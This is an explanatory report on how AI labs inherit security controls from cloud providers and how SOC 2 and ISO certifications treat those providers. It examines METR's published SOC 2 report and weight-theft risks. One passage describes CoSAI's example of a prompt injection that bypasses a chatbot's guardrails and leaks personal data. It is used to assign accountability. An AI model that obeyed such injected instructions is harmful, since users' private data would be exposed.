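# Inherited cloud controls and shared responsibility in AI lab certifications

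## What do AI labs rent from cloud companies, and what does it mean to inherit a control?

Auditors use "control" to mean any specific security safeguard they can test, such as a badge check or a regular review of who holds which password. An inherited control is one that a supplier operates but a company counts toward its own compliance. In cloud computing, for example, a company that rents servers in an Amazon building depends on door guards it did not hire and takes credit for them in its own security paperwork.

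Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, rent computing on a very large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion, according to its stock offering prospectus as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its main suppliers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses all three. The labs store their customers' conversations on the rented machines, along with their model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

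Most customers can't inspect a lab's security themselves, so they ask for credentials, of which three are especially common. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). An ISO certificate comes from a private certification body that audits a company's management system against a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which does not certify companies itself. A FedRAMP authorization clears a cloud service for use by US federal agencies. The government's FedRAMP program certifies the service, and agencies sign their own letters of authorization, which FedRAMP counts separately in its public marketplace.

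### Where the line runs

Cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between them and their customers. The model is easiest to picture as a stack.

The bottom layer is the building, with its fences, guards, power and cooling. The hardware inside it consists of servers, AI chips, disks and the cables between them. The next layer is virtualization, the software that splits one physical machine among several tenants and stops them from reading each other's memory. Each tenant's share of the machine needs an operating system, which somebody has to keep up to date. Identity covers the accounts, passwords and keys that determine who may log in and what they may do. The application is the code that does the tenant's work, which for a lab means training models or answering users' prompts. The top layer is data, including model weights.

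The type of service a customer buys determines how far up the stack the provider's duties reach. The three types are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means rented machines; platform as a service (PaaS), which means a managed platform on which customers build; and software as a service (SaaS), which means a finished product.

| Layer | Rented machines (IaaS) | Managed platform (PaaS) | Finished software (SaaS) |
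|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Virtualization | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Identity | Customer, with the provider's tools | Customer, with the provider's tools | Customer for its own users, provider for the rest |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Provider, though the customer chooses settings |
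| Data | Customer | Customer, with the provider's encryption | Customer decides what goes in, provider stores and encrypts it |

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, sets out a division of responsibilities for AI systems in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). When a customer rents machines, the provider is responsible for computing infrastructure, storage and networking, and the customer is responsible for the operating system, software frameworks, model serving, guardrails and monitoring. On a managed platform such as AWS Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, the provider also supplies a catalog of models and basic guardrails, while the customer designs the application and looks after its safety. With a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude, the customer is mostly responsible for settings, staff training and deciding which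 data to put in.

An AI lab is both a customer and a provider. OpenAI is a customer when it rents machines from Microsoft and a provider when it sells ChatGPT Enterprise to a bank. The bank inherits controls from OpenAI, some of which OpenAI inherited from Microsoft, so the bank's auditor is two companies away from the guards at Microsoft's data center. Sales through a cloud company's platform complicate this further, because a hospital that uses Claude on Bedrock has Amazon as its platform provider and Anthropic as the maker of the model.

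### Inherited, shared and customer-only controls

Data center guards are the clearest example of an inherited control. The provider hires them, trains them and decides whom they let in. The lab has no part in this, and its evidence that the guards do their job is normally an audit report the provider commissioned.

Patching, the installation of security fixes, is a shared control. On rented machines, the provider patches the virtualization software and the hardware's built-in code, while the lab patches its operating systems and its own programs. A processor flaw can require fixes from both, and a lab that promptly installs its own stays exposed until the provider does the same. A lab that moves to a managed platform has less to patch, but it still has to patch its own application.

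Access to a lab's own cloud accounts is a customer-only control. The lab decides which engineers hold an administrator's key and must cancel the key when one of them leaves. The provider's own security can't make up for a former employee's key that still works. "Customer-only" refers to who makes these decisions, but the provider's login software enforces them, so a mistake by the provider could still undo them. CoSAI similarly asks platform providers for the basic identity tools and leaves tenants to set their own access policies.

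CoSAI has its own labels for the three kinds. "Provider-managed" means the provider owns and operates the component and the customer inherits the controls. "Shared" means each party has defined obligations that complement the other's. "Customer-owned" means the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. The summary matrix that uses these labels is unclear. For rented machines, it marks the platform layer as customer-owned in the customer's row and provider-managed in the provider's row. By CoSAI's definitions, the same layer cannot be both, so presumably each row describes only that party's portion. The appendix tables are a better guide because they list the duties one by one.

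### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic names Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, and trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It publishes a list of its sub-processors, the suppliers that handle customers' data on its behalf. A copy dated July 21, 2026 on ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists Google Cloud, AWS and Azure as cloud infrastructure for all Anthropic products, and a Palantir cloud with FedRAMP status for Claude for Government. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

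A lab that inherits controls from a hyperscaler relies on a competitor to operate them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Claude, though all three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that such suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that would help them compete.

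Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's exclusive data center provider until January 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity*. By July 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* had six companies under cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, AWS and Cerebras. Microsoft processes customer data for OpenAI in 23 countries, while AWS does so only in the United States. The list covers customer data, so it doesn't show where OpenAI trains its models. At a New Mexico site under construction as part of OpenAI's Stargate program, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

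Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which also owns Google Cloud and designs the TPU chips. For work that stays on Google's machines, the lab and its host are parts of the same company. CoSAI's definition of a platform provider includes internal infrastructure teams, so its division of duties can still apply, but without a contract between two separate companies to back it.

Labs have also begun to set up data centers for their exclusive use, though other companies often own or operate them. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program with the infrastructure company Fluidstack for custom sites in Texas and New York. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes a broader approach called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips directly and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it. The first such facility opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing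 Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). For a group of new US sites, the investors Macquarie and GIC provide the money and own the buildings while Anthropic pays rent, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI has also leased a very large campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

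The guards at an Anthropic Direct site still work for another company. The lab has more control over the middle of the stack, perhaps including the virtualization layer, but it still inherits the controls at the bottom, now from a different supplier. An audit report on AWS's data centers isn't evidence about a building AWS doesn't run, so the lab needs new evidence from the company that runs it.

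### The credentials that OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Both labs advertise long lists of credentials, and the lists overlap heavily.

| Credential | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Types 1 and 2; the Type 2 criteria it lists are security, availability, confidentiality |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018 (cloud security and cloud privacy) | Yes | On a sales page, holder unclear |
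| ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy management) | Yes | Not on its list |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance STAR registry | Level 1, a self-assessment | Level 2, a third-party audit |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | For parts of ChatGPT that handle payments | Not on its list |
| FedRAMP | Moderate | High, on its government page in 2025 |
| TX-RAMP (the Texas state program) | Level 2 | Level 2 |

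A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. The latest Type 2 report on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. In *Security & privacy*, OpenAI says the infrastructure behind its products runs on "trusted cloud providers". It does not name the providers there or say which of the audited controls are theirs.

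OpenAI (2026) announced its FedRAMP Moderate authorization on April 27, 2026. The authorization came through the program's faster "20x" route and covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the interface through which programmers use OpenAI's models. The package that agencies can review includes a statement of shared-responsibility expectations, so in this case at least, a buyer can ask to see how duties are divided.

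For its commercial products, Anthropic claims SOC 2 Types 1 and 2, ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and a configuration ready for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the Level 2 entry, which rests on the ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) lists the Texas credential, which covers Claude for Enterprise.

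Two other Anthropic pages show how inheritance can make it unclear who holds the certifications in a list like this. *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* promotes Claude on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, and lists ISO 27017, ISO 27018 and STAR among the security certifications without specifying whether Anthropic or the cloud company holds them. An August 2025 version of *Responsible AI that meets government needs* listed FedRAMP High beside Claude for Government, Claude on Bedrock and Claude on Vertex AI. Amazon and Google presumably hold the authorizations for their own platforms. A buyer who wants to know whose controls an assessor tested has to ask for the documents.

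The scope of a lab's certifications matters as much as their number. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) matches frameworks to products, and every row is something a customer can use, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the API or the coding assistant Codex. There is no row for training clusters or research systems, where the weights of unreleased models would be stored. FedRAMP applies to two separate government versions. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the certification attaches to the cloud service on the FedRAMP Marketplace (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to that service without announcing a new authorization. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does cover its models, but that standard concerns how a company manages AI in general, so it is weak evidence about who can copy the weights.

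### One accountable party

CoSAI's governing board approved its framework on May 26, 2026. The framework builds on earlier three-layer models from Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance, and its contributors include Cisco, Intel, Meta, IBM and Anthropic, according to CoSAI (2026). It is meant to prevent a common dispute after incidents, in which the model's maker blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its tenant, and the application's developers blame the model's limits.

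The framework has five layers, which differ from the technical stack because they follow who makes decisions as well as what runs where:

- AI Business and Usage is about regulation, policy and the decision to deploy AI at all.
- AI Information is about data: who owns it, who may see it, and which AI tools employees use without permission.
- AI Application belongs to the teams that build products on top of models.
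- AI Platform is the infrastructure and the services that host and run models.
- AI Model Provider is the development of the model itself, including training data and known weaknesses.

CoSAI applies one principle to all of these, which is that each activity has exactly one accountable party. "Accountable" is meant in the narrow project-management sense: the accountable party answers for the result, and others may do the work or support it. The cloud provider is accountable for computing infrastructure, with support from the model's maker, and the roles are reversed for the model's safety and security systems.

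Keeping up SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP is a task for the platform provider. That sounds like a job for Amazon or Microsoft, but CoSAI counts "model API services" as platform providers too, alongside the cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such services. Each lab therefore has its own certifications to maintain on top of a cloud provider's, and the framework does not explain how one set should refer to the other. (In SOC 2 work the usual answer is the carve-out method, which names the supplier and leaves its controls out of the examination.)

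CoSAI's worked example is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. The attack gets past the guardrails of a customer service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for isolating tenants from each other, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application's developer should have built input checks and prevented the chatbot from accessing the personal data, and the company that deployed the chatbot should have classified that data and prepared a response plan. Each party can perform its task alone, and investigators can ask which layer's controls failed.

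Protecting model weights fits this pattern less well, and CoSAI does little to make it fit. The framework mentions model theft once, in a sample prompt that users can give an AI system to assign owners to various risks. The prompt asks for a primary owner, shared owners, an owner for each control and someone to verify them, which is looser than having a single accountable party. CoSAI also relaxes the principle for highly autonomous AI agents, giving the agent platform and the application's developer "shared accountability" for the agent's behavior.

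A defender of the rule would answer that weight protection consists of many tasks, each of which can have its own accountable party. The lab can be accountable for its administrator keys and encryption choices, and the cloud provider for its buildings, its virtualization software and the conduct of its staff. That is a fair way to divide the tasks, and any workable contract would probably do the same. But either party can do its own tasks perfectly and the weights can still be stolen through a failure in the other's, because the two guard different routes to the weights. The chatbot's defenses, by contrast, mostly back one another up, so a developer who keeps personal data out of reach prevents the leak even when the model falls for the attack. With weights, a thief who has a lab engineer's credentials may never encounter the provider's defenses, and a dishonest technician at the provider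 may never need the lab's credentials.

The lab is the natural candidate to answer for the result, since it owns the weights and chose where to put them. Being "accountable" in CoSAI's sense does not require the lab to do all the work, but the lab does need evidence about the part it cannot do. From a cloud provider, CoSAI suggests at a minimum a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a summary of penetration tests (attacks that the provider commissions on its own systems) and commitments on incident response. From a model's maker, it suggests documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, results of adversarial testing and a list of software components. None of the items from the model's maker covers where the weights are stored or who can read them. A lab that accepts accountability on these terms is answering for the cloud provider's technicians. It has to judge their ability to reach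 its machines, known as operator access, largely from a report that the provider paid for.

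## How does a SOC 2 report treat the cloud provider?

Most SOC 2 reports use the carve-out method for the cloud provider. The company that commissions the report lists the safeguards it expects the provider to operate, and the auditor's opinion holds only if the provider operates them.

A SOC 2 report starts with management's description of its system. Management also signs an assertion, a formal statement that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. The accounting firm then gives its opinion on both, and in a Type 2 report it adds its tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

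The AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025), which accountants cite as DC section 200, contains the criteria for the description. *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* (Seigler, Lipschultz and colleagues, 2023) lists all nine. DC5 covers the company's own controls, and DC6 covers the controls it expects its customers to operate. DC7 covers suppliers whose controls the company needs, together with its own, to have reasonable (high but not absolute) assurance of keeping its commitments to customers. Such a supplier is called a subservice organization.

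Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that a supplier is a subservice organization if its controls are necessary. Most suppliers, such as the company that sells the office coffee, don't meet this definition, but the company that runs the servers does. Many cases are less clear, and management makes the initial decision.

### Carving the provider out, or bringing it in

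Management also chooses between two ways of handling a subservice organization. The carve-out method works like this:

1. Management describes what the supplier does, such as hosting servers, and identifies which of the Trust Services Criteria depend on it.
2. Management lists the types of controls it assumes the supplier operates, which are the complementary subservice organization controls. An entry might be one line to the effect that the supplier restricts entry to its data centers. The supplier's actual locks and guard rosters do not appear.
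3. The auditor evaluates the types of controls on that list, under a passage of the AICPA's 2018 guide that Unified Compliance reproduces.
4. The auditor decides whether the company has appropriate ways of monitoring the supplier, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.
5. The auditor examines the company's own controls and gives an opinion on them, on the condition that the supplier's assumed controls work.

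Under the inclusive method, management describes the supplier's services and controls alongside its own. The auditor also tests the supplier's controls, and Schneider Downs notes that the results appear in the same section of the report as the other test results. The supplier's management must also sign a separate assertion and a letter of representation, which confirms to the auditor that what it has disclosed is true and complete. According to Linford & Company, another accounting firm, the inclusive method changes every section of the report.

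Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for compliance software, describes the inclusive method as uncommon. The audit firm Schellman says the choice of method depends on whether the supplier will fully cooperate with an audit.

A hyperscaler has little reason to cooperate with the inclusive method, because it already pays for one large audit and gives every customer the result. AWS's latest audit covers 188 services over the twelve months to March 31, 2026, according to its *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026). Under the inclusive method, AWS would have to sign a new assertion for each customer that asked and let each customer's auditor into its buildings, mostly to repeat tests that its own auditor had just done. The customer would also pay more, since carving AWS out leaves fewer controls to test and should lower the fee, as Linford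 & Company point out. A lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing has more bargaining power than most customers and could ask for more than the standard report, but AWS built its compliance program to avoid separate audits for each customer.

The AICPA doesn't allow a carve-out in SOC for Cybersecurity, a separate examination that covers an organization's whole security program. According to the Department of Labor comparison, management is responsible for every control in that program, including those that a third party performs, and has to address all of them in its description. The report is also suitable for the general public. A lab that chose this examination therefore couldn't exclude its cloud provider's controls, though the auditor would presumably still rely on the provider's own SOC 2 report for much of the evidence.

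### METR's report on itself

Full SOC 2 reports rarely become public, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) did. METR is a nonprofit with a staff of about 30 that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It isn't a lab, but it lists the performance, identity or even the existence of labs' unreleased models among its most sensitive data.

METR's SOC 2 report covers the platform where METR runs its evaluations. Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, examined the design of the platform's security controls as of August 1, 2025. This was a Type 1 examination, so Insight gave no opinion on whether the controls worked in practice. METR used the carve-out method for AWS, and Insight stated that it had not evaluated the design or operation of AWS's controls.

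In Insight's opinion, METR's controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its commitments, provided that those controls operated effectively and AWS applied the complementary controls that METR assumed. The AICPA's guide includes a model report for this situation, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*, so the conditions are standard and don't suggest that Insight doubted AWS.

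In a Type 2 report, the auditor tests the company's own controls over a period, so the auditor no longer has to assume they worked when giving an opinion on how they operated, but still has to assume that the supplier's controls did. One example is the *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) from Iterative, an AI data company that also runs on AWS. Its auditor, Prescient Assurance, concluded that Iterative's controls had operated effectively enough for Iterative to keep its commitments, if the assumed supplier controls had operated effectively too.

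An opinion in this form can be correct even when the supplier fails. If an AWS guard had let a stranger into a server room on August 1, 2025, Insight would not have had to retract its opinion, because it never stated that AWS's guards did their job. The opinion covers only part of the system and is conditional on the rest working, but a customer who reads "SOC 2 compliant" on a sales page probably takes it as a statement about the whole system.

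### Two assumed controls and eleven services

METR assumes that AWS has two controls in place, physical security at its data centers (criterion CC6.4, on physical access) and destruction of hardware that has hosted METR's systems (part of CC6.5, on disposal). "CC" stands for the common criteria, which apply to every SOC 2 security examination. METR lists no controls of its own under CC6.4 and explains that AWS is responsible for that criterion.

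METR's platform runs on eleven AWS services and depends on AWS for much more than guards and disposal. The third column below is an analysis of what those services require and does not come from METR's report.

| AWS services | METR's use | What METR also needs from AWS |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 | Rented virtual servers | Isolation from other customers on the same machine, patches to the host software, limits on AWS staff who administer it |
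| EKS, Lambda | Managed containers and short programs that run on demand | The same isolation, and secure management software |
| S3, DynamoDB | Evaluation logs and records of each run | A correct permission check on every request, reliable deletion, limits on which AWS staff can read stored data |
| IAM | Permissions | Software that enforces METR's access rules exactly |
| Load balancers, API Gateway | Incoming and internal traffic | Safe handling of traffic that AWS's systems may decrypt |
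| CloudWatch, EventBridge | Logs and event messages | Complete records that nobody at AWS can quietly alter |
| ECR | Stored copies of METR's software | Protection against someone swapping in a different copy |

None of the needs in that column is among METR's assumed controls. Criterion CC6.1 concerns logical access, meaning access through software rather than physical access. METR lists eleven controls of its own there and no dependence on AWS, although every one of those controls that applies to the rented machines depends on AWS's virtualization software and permission checks.

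The AWS condition covers only the controls that METR assumed. If AWS's isolation between customers had failed on August 1, 2025, but its guards and disposal crews had done their jobs, AWS would still have met the condition. Read literally, the opinion would then give reasonable assurance that METR's system kept out unauthorized users, even though another customer on the same physical machine might have been reading its memory. A longer list of assumed controls would have made the opinion weaker but more accurate.

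METR is following the usual practice here. Iterative lists five controls it assumes AWS has in place, all concerning the building: restricted entry, cameras and guards, fire suppression, backup power, and maintenance of the environmental equipment. SANS Institute's *SOC 2 & AWS Shared Responsibility* describes the same practice, in which AWS covers the physical and environmental criteria and the customer promises to read AWS's report. This has some logic, because the customer has no controls at all over the building, and its auditor would have nothing to put under the criterion without including the supplier. For logical access, the customer has many controls of its own to list, so it is easy to overlook that the supplier's are missing.

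For an AI lab, this custom puts the less important controls first. Fire suppression keeps a service running, but a thief who wants model weights would look for a flaw in the isolation between customers or for someone at the provider with the right access.

METR has some protection against AWS insiders. It encrypts its data stores, though it doesn't specify in the relevant control who holds the keys. If AWS's systems hold them, the encryption stops someone who steals a disk but does much less against an AWS employee with high-level access. METR also lists client-side encryption, which means encrypting data before sending it to AWS, as one of the methods it has used for collaborators' secrets. That would protect stored data much better, but METR mentions it in the description of its data, not among the controls it lists against the criteria.

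AWS's own audits cover all eleven of these services, which appear in its *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024). In that report, AWS's management asserts that its controls were effective from October 2023 through September 2024. AWS counts the host operating system and the virtualization software as part of the infrastructure it runs. So AWS may well have evidence about isolation and staff access, but METR's list gives readers no reason to look for it.

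METR's decision to treat AWS as its only subservice organization is also open to question. METR uses Auth0 to manage logins and Datadog to detect intrusions, but the report lists both as ordinary software. A failure at Auth0 could let the wrong person in, so Auth0's controls are arguably necessary in the sense of DC7. Seigler and colleagues tell companies to ask whether the supplier of each software tool behind their controls is a vendor or a subservice organization. Outside readers can ask this about Auth0 only because METR published its list of tools.

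Lists like these can also go out of date. Iterative disclosed that it had moved some of its computing to Google Cloud within the past year, but all five of its assumed controls are AWS's. Iterative also assigned CC6.4, the physical security criterion, to AWS, then a page later marked physical security as not relevant because its system is in the cloud. These entries conflict because Iterative can't depend on AWS to meet a criterion that doesn't apply to its system. METR avoided the conflict by keeping CC6.4 in its list and naming AWS as the responsible party.

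### Who configures METR's servers?

METR's description makes AWS responsible for "designing and configuring the METR processing system architecture within AWS", which seems to conflict with the way AWS works. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, as summarized in Konfirmity's *SOC 2 Cloud Compliance on AWS*, the customer does that job by setting up permissions, encryption, logging and network configuration.

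The rest of METR's report fits AWS's version. METR manages changes to its infrastructure with OpenTofu, a tool that sets up cloud resources from written instructions, and lists configuring its firewalls as one of its own controls. METR writes that it chose a managed platform partly to avoid the complexity of network configuration. That is a fair description of services such as Lambda, but EC2 is plain rented machines. The sentence is probably loose or borrowed wording rather than a sign that METR's engineers misunderstand who configures their servers.

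It still matters, because Insight's opinion covers the description as well as the controls. Insight concluded that METR had presented its system in accordance with the description criteria "in all material respects", so the auditor either missed the sentence or thought it immaterial. The sentence would be harder to dismiss in a lab's report, because if someone left a storage bucket full of model weights open to the internet, AWS would regard that configuration error as the customer's.

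AWS's SOC 2 report assumes that AWS's customers, including METR, operate certain safeguards. Auditors call these customers user entities and the safeguards complementary user entity controls. An AWS guide includes advice on putting the controls in place. AWS's auditor doesn't test them, and AWS itself is outside what METR's auditor tests.

The two reports therefore give a complete account only if AWS's auditor tested every control that METR assumes AWS has, and METR performs every control that AWS assumes its customers have. On paper, the reports don't match on configuration, because METR's description assigns it to AWS and AWS's shared responsibility model assigns it to the customer. METR's own controls seem to cover it, but a reader has to work that out from the list of controls and disregard the description.

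The cloud provider's customers can in turn assign controls to their own users. Iterative lists six controls that its users must operate, including periodic reviews of who has access. METR states that its users don't need to operate any, which is plausible for a platform that only METR's staff operate.

AWS's own 2024 report covers Bedrock but excludes the models offered there from the design of the controls it describes. A company that uses Claude on Bedrock could therefore have reports from AWS and Anthropic that each exclude the other's part. AWS's exclusion is a single sentence, and it isn't clear whether it applies only to how the models behave or also to the protection of the files that contain their weights.

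### What the auditor examined and what METR reads

METR's management reads AWS's SOC 2 report once a year, or delegates the task, and carries out a risk analysis of AWS at least annually. This review is the only link in METR's report between METR's own security and any test of AWS's security.

Insight didn't test AWS or report on how well METR read AWS's report. METR lists a general control, a program for managing third parties that includes an inventory of critical vendors and a review of each at least once a year. Insight found the controls suitably designed, which here means roughly that an annual review is sensible. A Type 1 opinion doesn't cover whether anyone at METR opened AWS's report in 2025, noticed an exception in it or followed one up. A Type 2 auditor would also look for evidence that the review took place, but that would only be evidence that somebody had read a report about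 AWS's controls, not a test of the controls themselves.

METR adds that it monitors AWS's services through daily operations to make sure the expected controls are working. Iterative's report contains nearly the same sentence, which suggests the wording comes from a template. Daily use shows whether servers are up, but it can't show whether a guard checks badges or a technician wipes a disk before throwing it out, which are the two controls METR assumes.

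Iterative's report also shows how a Type 2 auditor tests a cloud system. Prescient Assurance used interviews, observation, and inspection of documents and settings, and it repeated controls to see whether they gave the same result. The auditor checked that the system could survive an outage by inspecting Iterative's settings for load balancers and for spreading its servers across several data centers, and reported "No exceptions noted."

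That test examines Iterative's side of the boundary with AWS. The auditor confirmed that Iterative had chosen the right settings, but checking whether AWS's systems apply those settings correctly is the job of AWS's auditor. The same would be true of a lab. Its auditor can confirm that only a few employees are on the list of people with access to the storage that holds customer data. That list would not include the provider's own administrators, who do not need an account with the lab to do their work.

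### What outsiders can read

Readers who aren't customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't repeat the last few pages' analysis of METR for those labs. OpenAI makes its latest SOC 2 report available to authenticated users of its portal, and Anthropic takes requests for its compliance documents through its own portal.

The software company Salesforce hosts SOC 2 reports from its suppliers. The terms on its *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI allow readers to use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company. Readers may share it with colleagues who need it and are bound to secrecy, but they need OpenAI's written consent to share it with third parties. Microsoft's report on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, is on a separate Salesforce page (2025) under similar terms. A customer who uses the models both directly from OpenAI and through Azure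 needs both reports, and would need permission to publish a finding that each company had left the same control to the other.

The SOC 2 format also limits who a report is for. Insight restricted its report to METR, METR's current and prospective users and business partners, practitioners who serve them, and regulators, all with enough knowledge to understand it. METR still published the report on its website, where anyone can read it, but Insight did not write its opinion for general readers.

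The AICPA's SOC 3 report is a shorter version for the general public that omits the auditor's tests and results. OpenAI had one for October to December 2022, the quarter in which it released ChatGPT. A copy is on a document-sharing site, so its origin is less certain than if it were on OpenAI's own pages. The report carved out Azure, then OpenAI's exclusive host, and its section on assumed controls does not name any specific control that Azure was supposed to operate. Readers could see that the result depended on Azure but not what Azure had to do, whereas METR's two-item list at least lets a reader ask whether AWS did those two things. OpenAI's full SOC 2 report may have contained the details.

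A newer SOC 3 report may exist. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' security credentials, recorded in June 2026 that a public SOC 3 report could be downloaded from OpenAI's portal, but the portal's update notices mention only SOC 2 reports. A current SOC 3 report would be useful even if it had as little detail as the old one, because OpenAI now lists six cloud companies among its suppliers and a carve-out report has to identify the ones it leaves out.

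An outsider can learn that a lab has a SOC 2 report and which categories, products and period it covers, but not which hosts the lab carved out, what the lab assumed each host does, or whether the auditor found exceptions. Anyone who wants to know whether the report addresses the cloud provider's staff or isolation between customers has to become a customer and keep the answer confidential.

Labs have a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because a full report describes a company's defenses in detail. METR's report names its security tools and gives its three-day deadline for critical patches, and a lab with valuable weights attracts more capable attackers than METR does. But a lab could release the one page that lists the assumed controls and keep the rest private. That page describes each of the provider's duties in only a line or two, and OpenAI already publishes the names of its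 cloud hosts.

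## What do ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates say about a lab's cloud provider?

A lab's ISO certificate is evidence that the lab has a process for managing its cloud provider. It is only indirect evidence that the provider is secure, because the certification body audits the lab and doesn't have to test the provider. Unlike a SOC 2 report that carves out the provider, the certificate doesn't list what the lab assumes the provider does.

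ISO 27001 covers information security and ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI, but both are standards for management systems. A management system is the set of policies, assigned duties and regular checks that a company uses to find its risks and deal with them. Both standards have mandatory clauses numbered 4 to 10 and a list of controls called Annex A, as Gierl (2026), of the audit firm Schellman, explains in *ISO 42001*. Certification under ISO 27001 works roughly like this:

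1. The company chooses a scope, meaning the products, teams and locations that the system covers.
2. It assesses the risks within that scope and decides how to treat each one.
3. It compares its chosen controls with the 93 in Annex A and writes a statement of applicability. The statement lists the controls it applies and why, and gives a reason for every Annex A control it leaves out.
4. A certification body audits a sample of the system and issues a certificate that states the scope.
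5. The certification body returns for surveillance audits until the certificate expires, usually after three years.

A provider's certificate doesn't pass to its customers. AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* states, "Your organization is not automatically certified by association," though it adds that AWS's certificate may make it easier for customers to get their own. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* repeats the warning. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use the company's Copilot certificate in their own assessments but must hire an assessor for their own controls. When Microsoft announced a certificate for its AI model catalog in 2025, it described customers as "inheriting governance controls", but this doesn't mean they inherit the certificate.

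Certifiers are modest about what a certificate proves. EY CertifyPoint (2023), a Dutch certification body, wrote on AWS's ISO 27001 certificate that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of AWS, because the assessment relies on samples. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft states that ISO 27001 audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity". Microsoft, by contrast, tells customers that its yearly audits validate that its controls are "in place and operating effectively". The auditors may well have found that in their samples, but anyone who wants to see the tests needs the SOC 2 report. EY CertifyPoint's (2026) quality-management certificate for Google refers readers to a separate report on the same subject under the AICPA's standards.

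### Five controls for managing a supplier

Annex A of ISO 27001:2022 has five controls that bear directly on a cloud provider. All of them are duties of the customer.

| Control | Subject | What it requires of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| 5.19 | Supplier relationships | Procedures for managing the security risks of using the provider |
| 5.20 | Supplier agreements | Security requirements that the lab and the provider have agreed on |
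| 5.21 | Technology supply chain | Procedures for managing risks that come from further up the chain, such as the provider's own suppliers |
| 5.22 | Monitoring, review and change | Regular review of the provider's security practices and service, and management of changes to them |
| 5.23 | Cloud services | Processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services |

Control 5.23 is new in the 2022 edition of ISO 27001. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.23*, a guide to the control, says it was added because cloud services don't fit neatly into ordinary supplier management, mainly due to the shared responsibility model.

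An auditor checking these controls at a lab would look at the lab's records on, say, AWS: the contract, AWS's latest audit reports, the lab's notes on those reports, and its decisions about any problems in them. A lab with complete and current records should pass. If the notes show that nobody followed up a serious exception in AWS's SOC 2 report, the auditor could raise a nonconformity, a formal finding that the lab has failed to meet a requirement. The finding would be about the lab's follow-up, and AWS would not have to act on it.

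### The building in the statement of applicability

Annex A also has 14 physical controls, numbered 7.1 to 7.14, which include secure perimeters, controlled entry and safe disposal of equipment. A lab that rents its machines can't operate these controls at the data center, so it has to decide how to record them.

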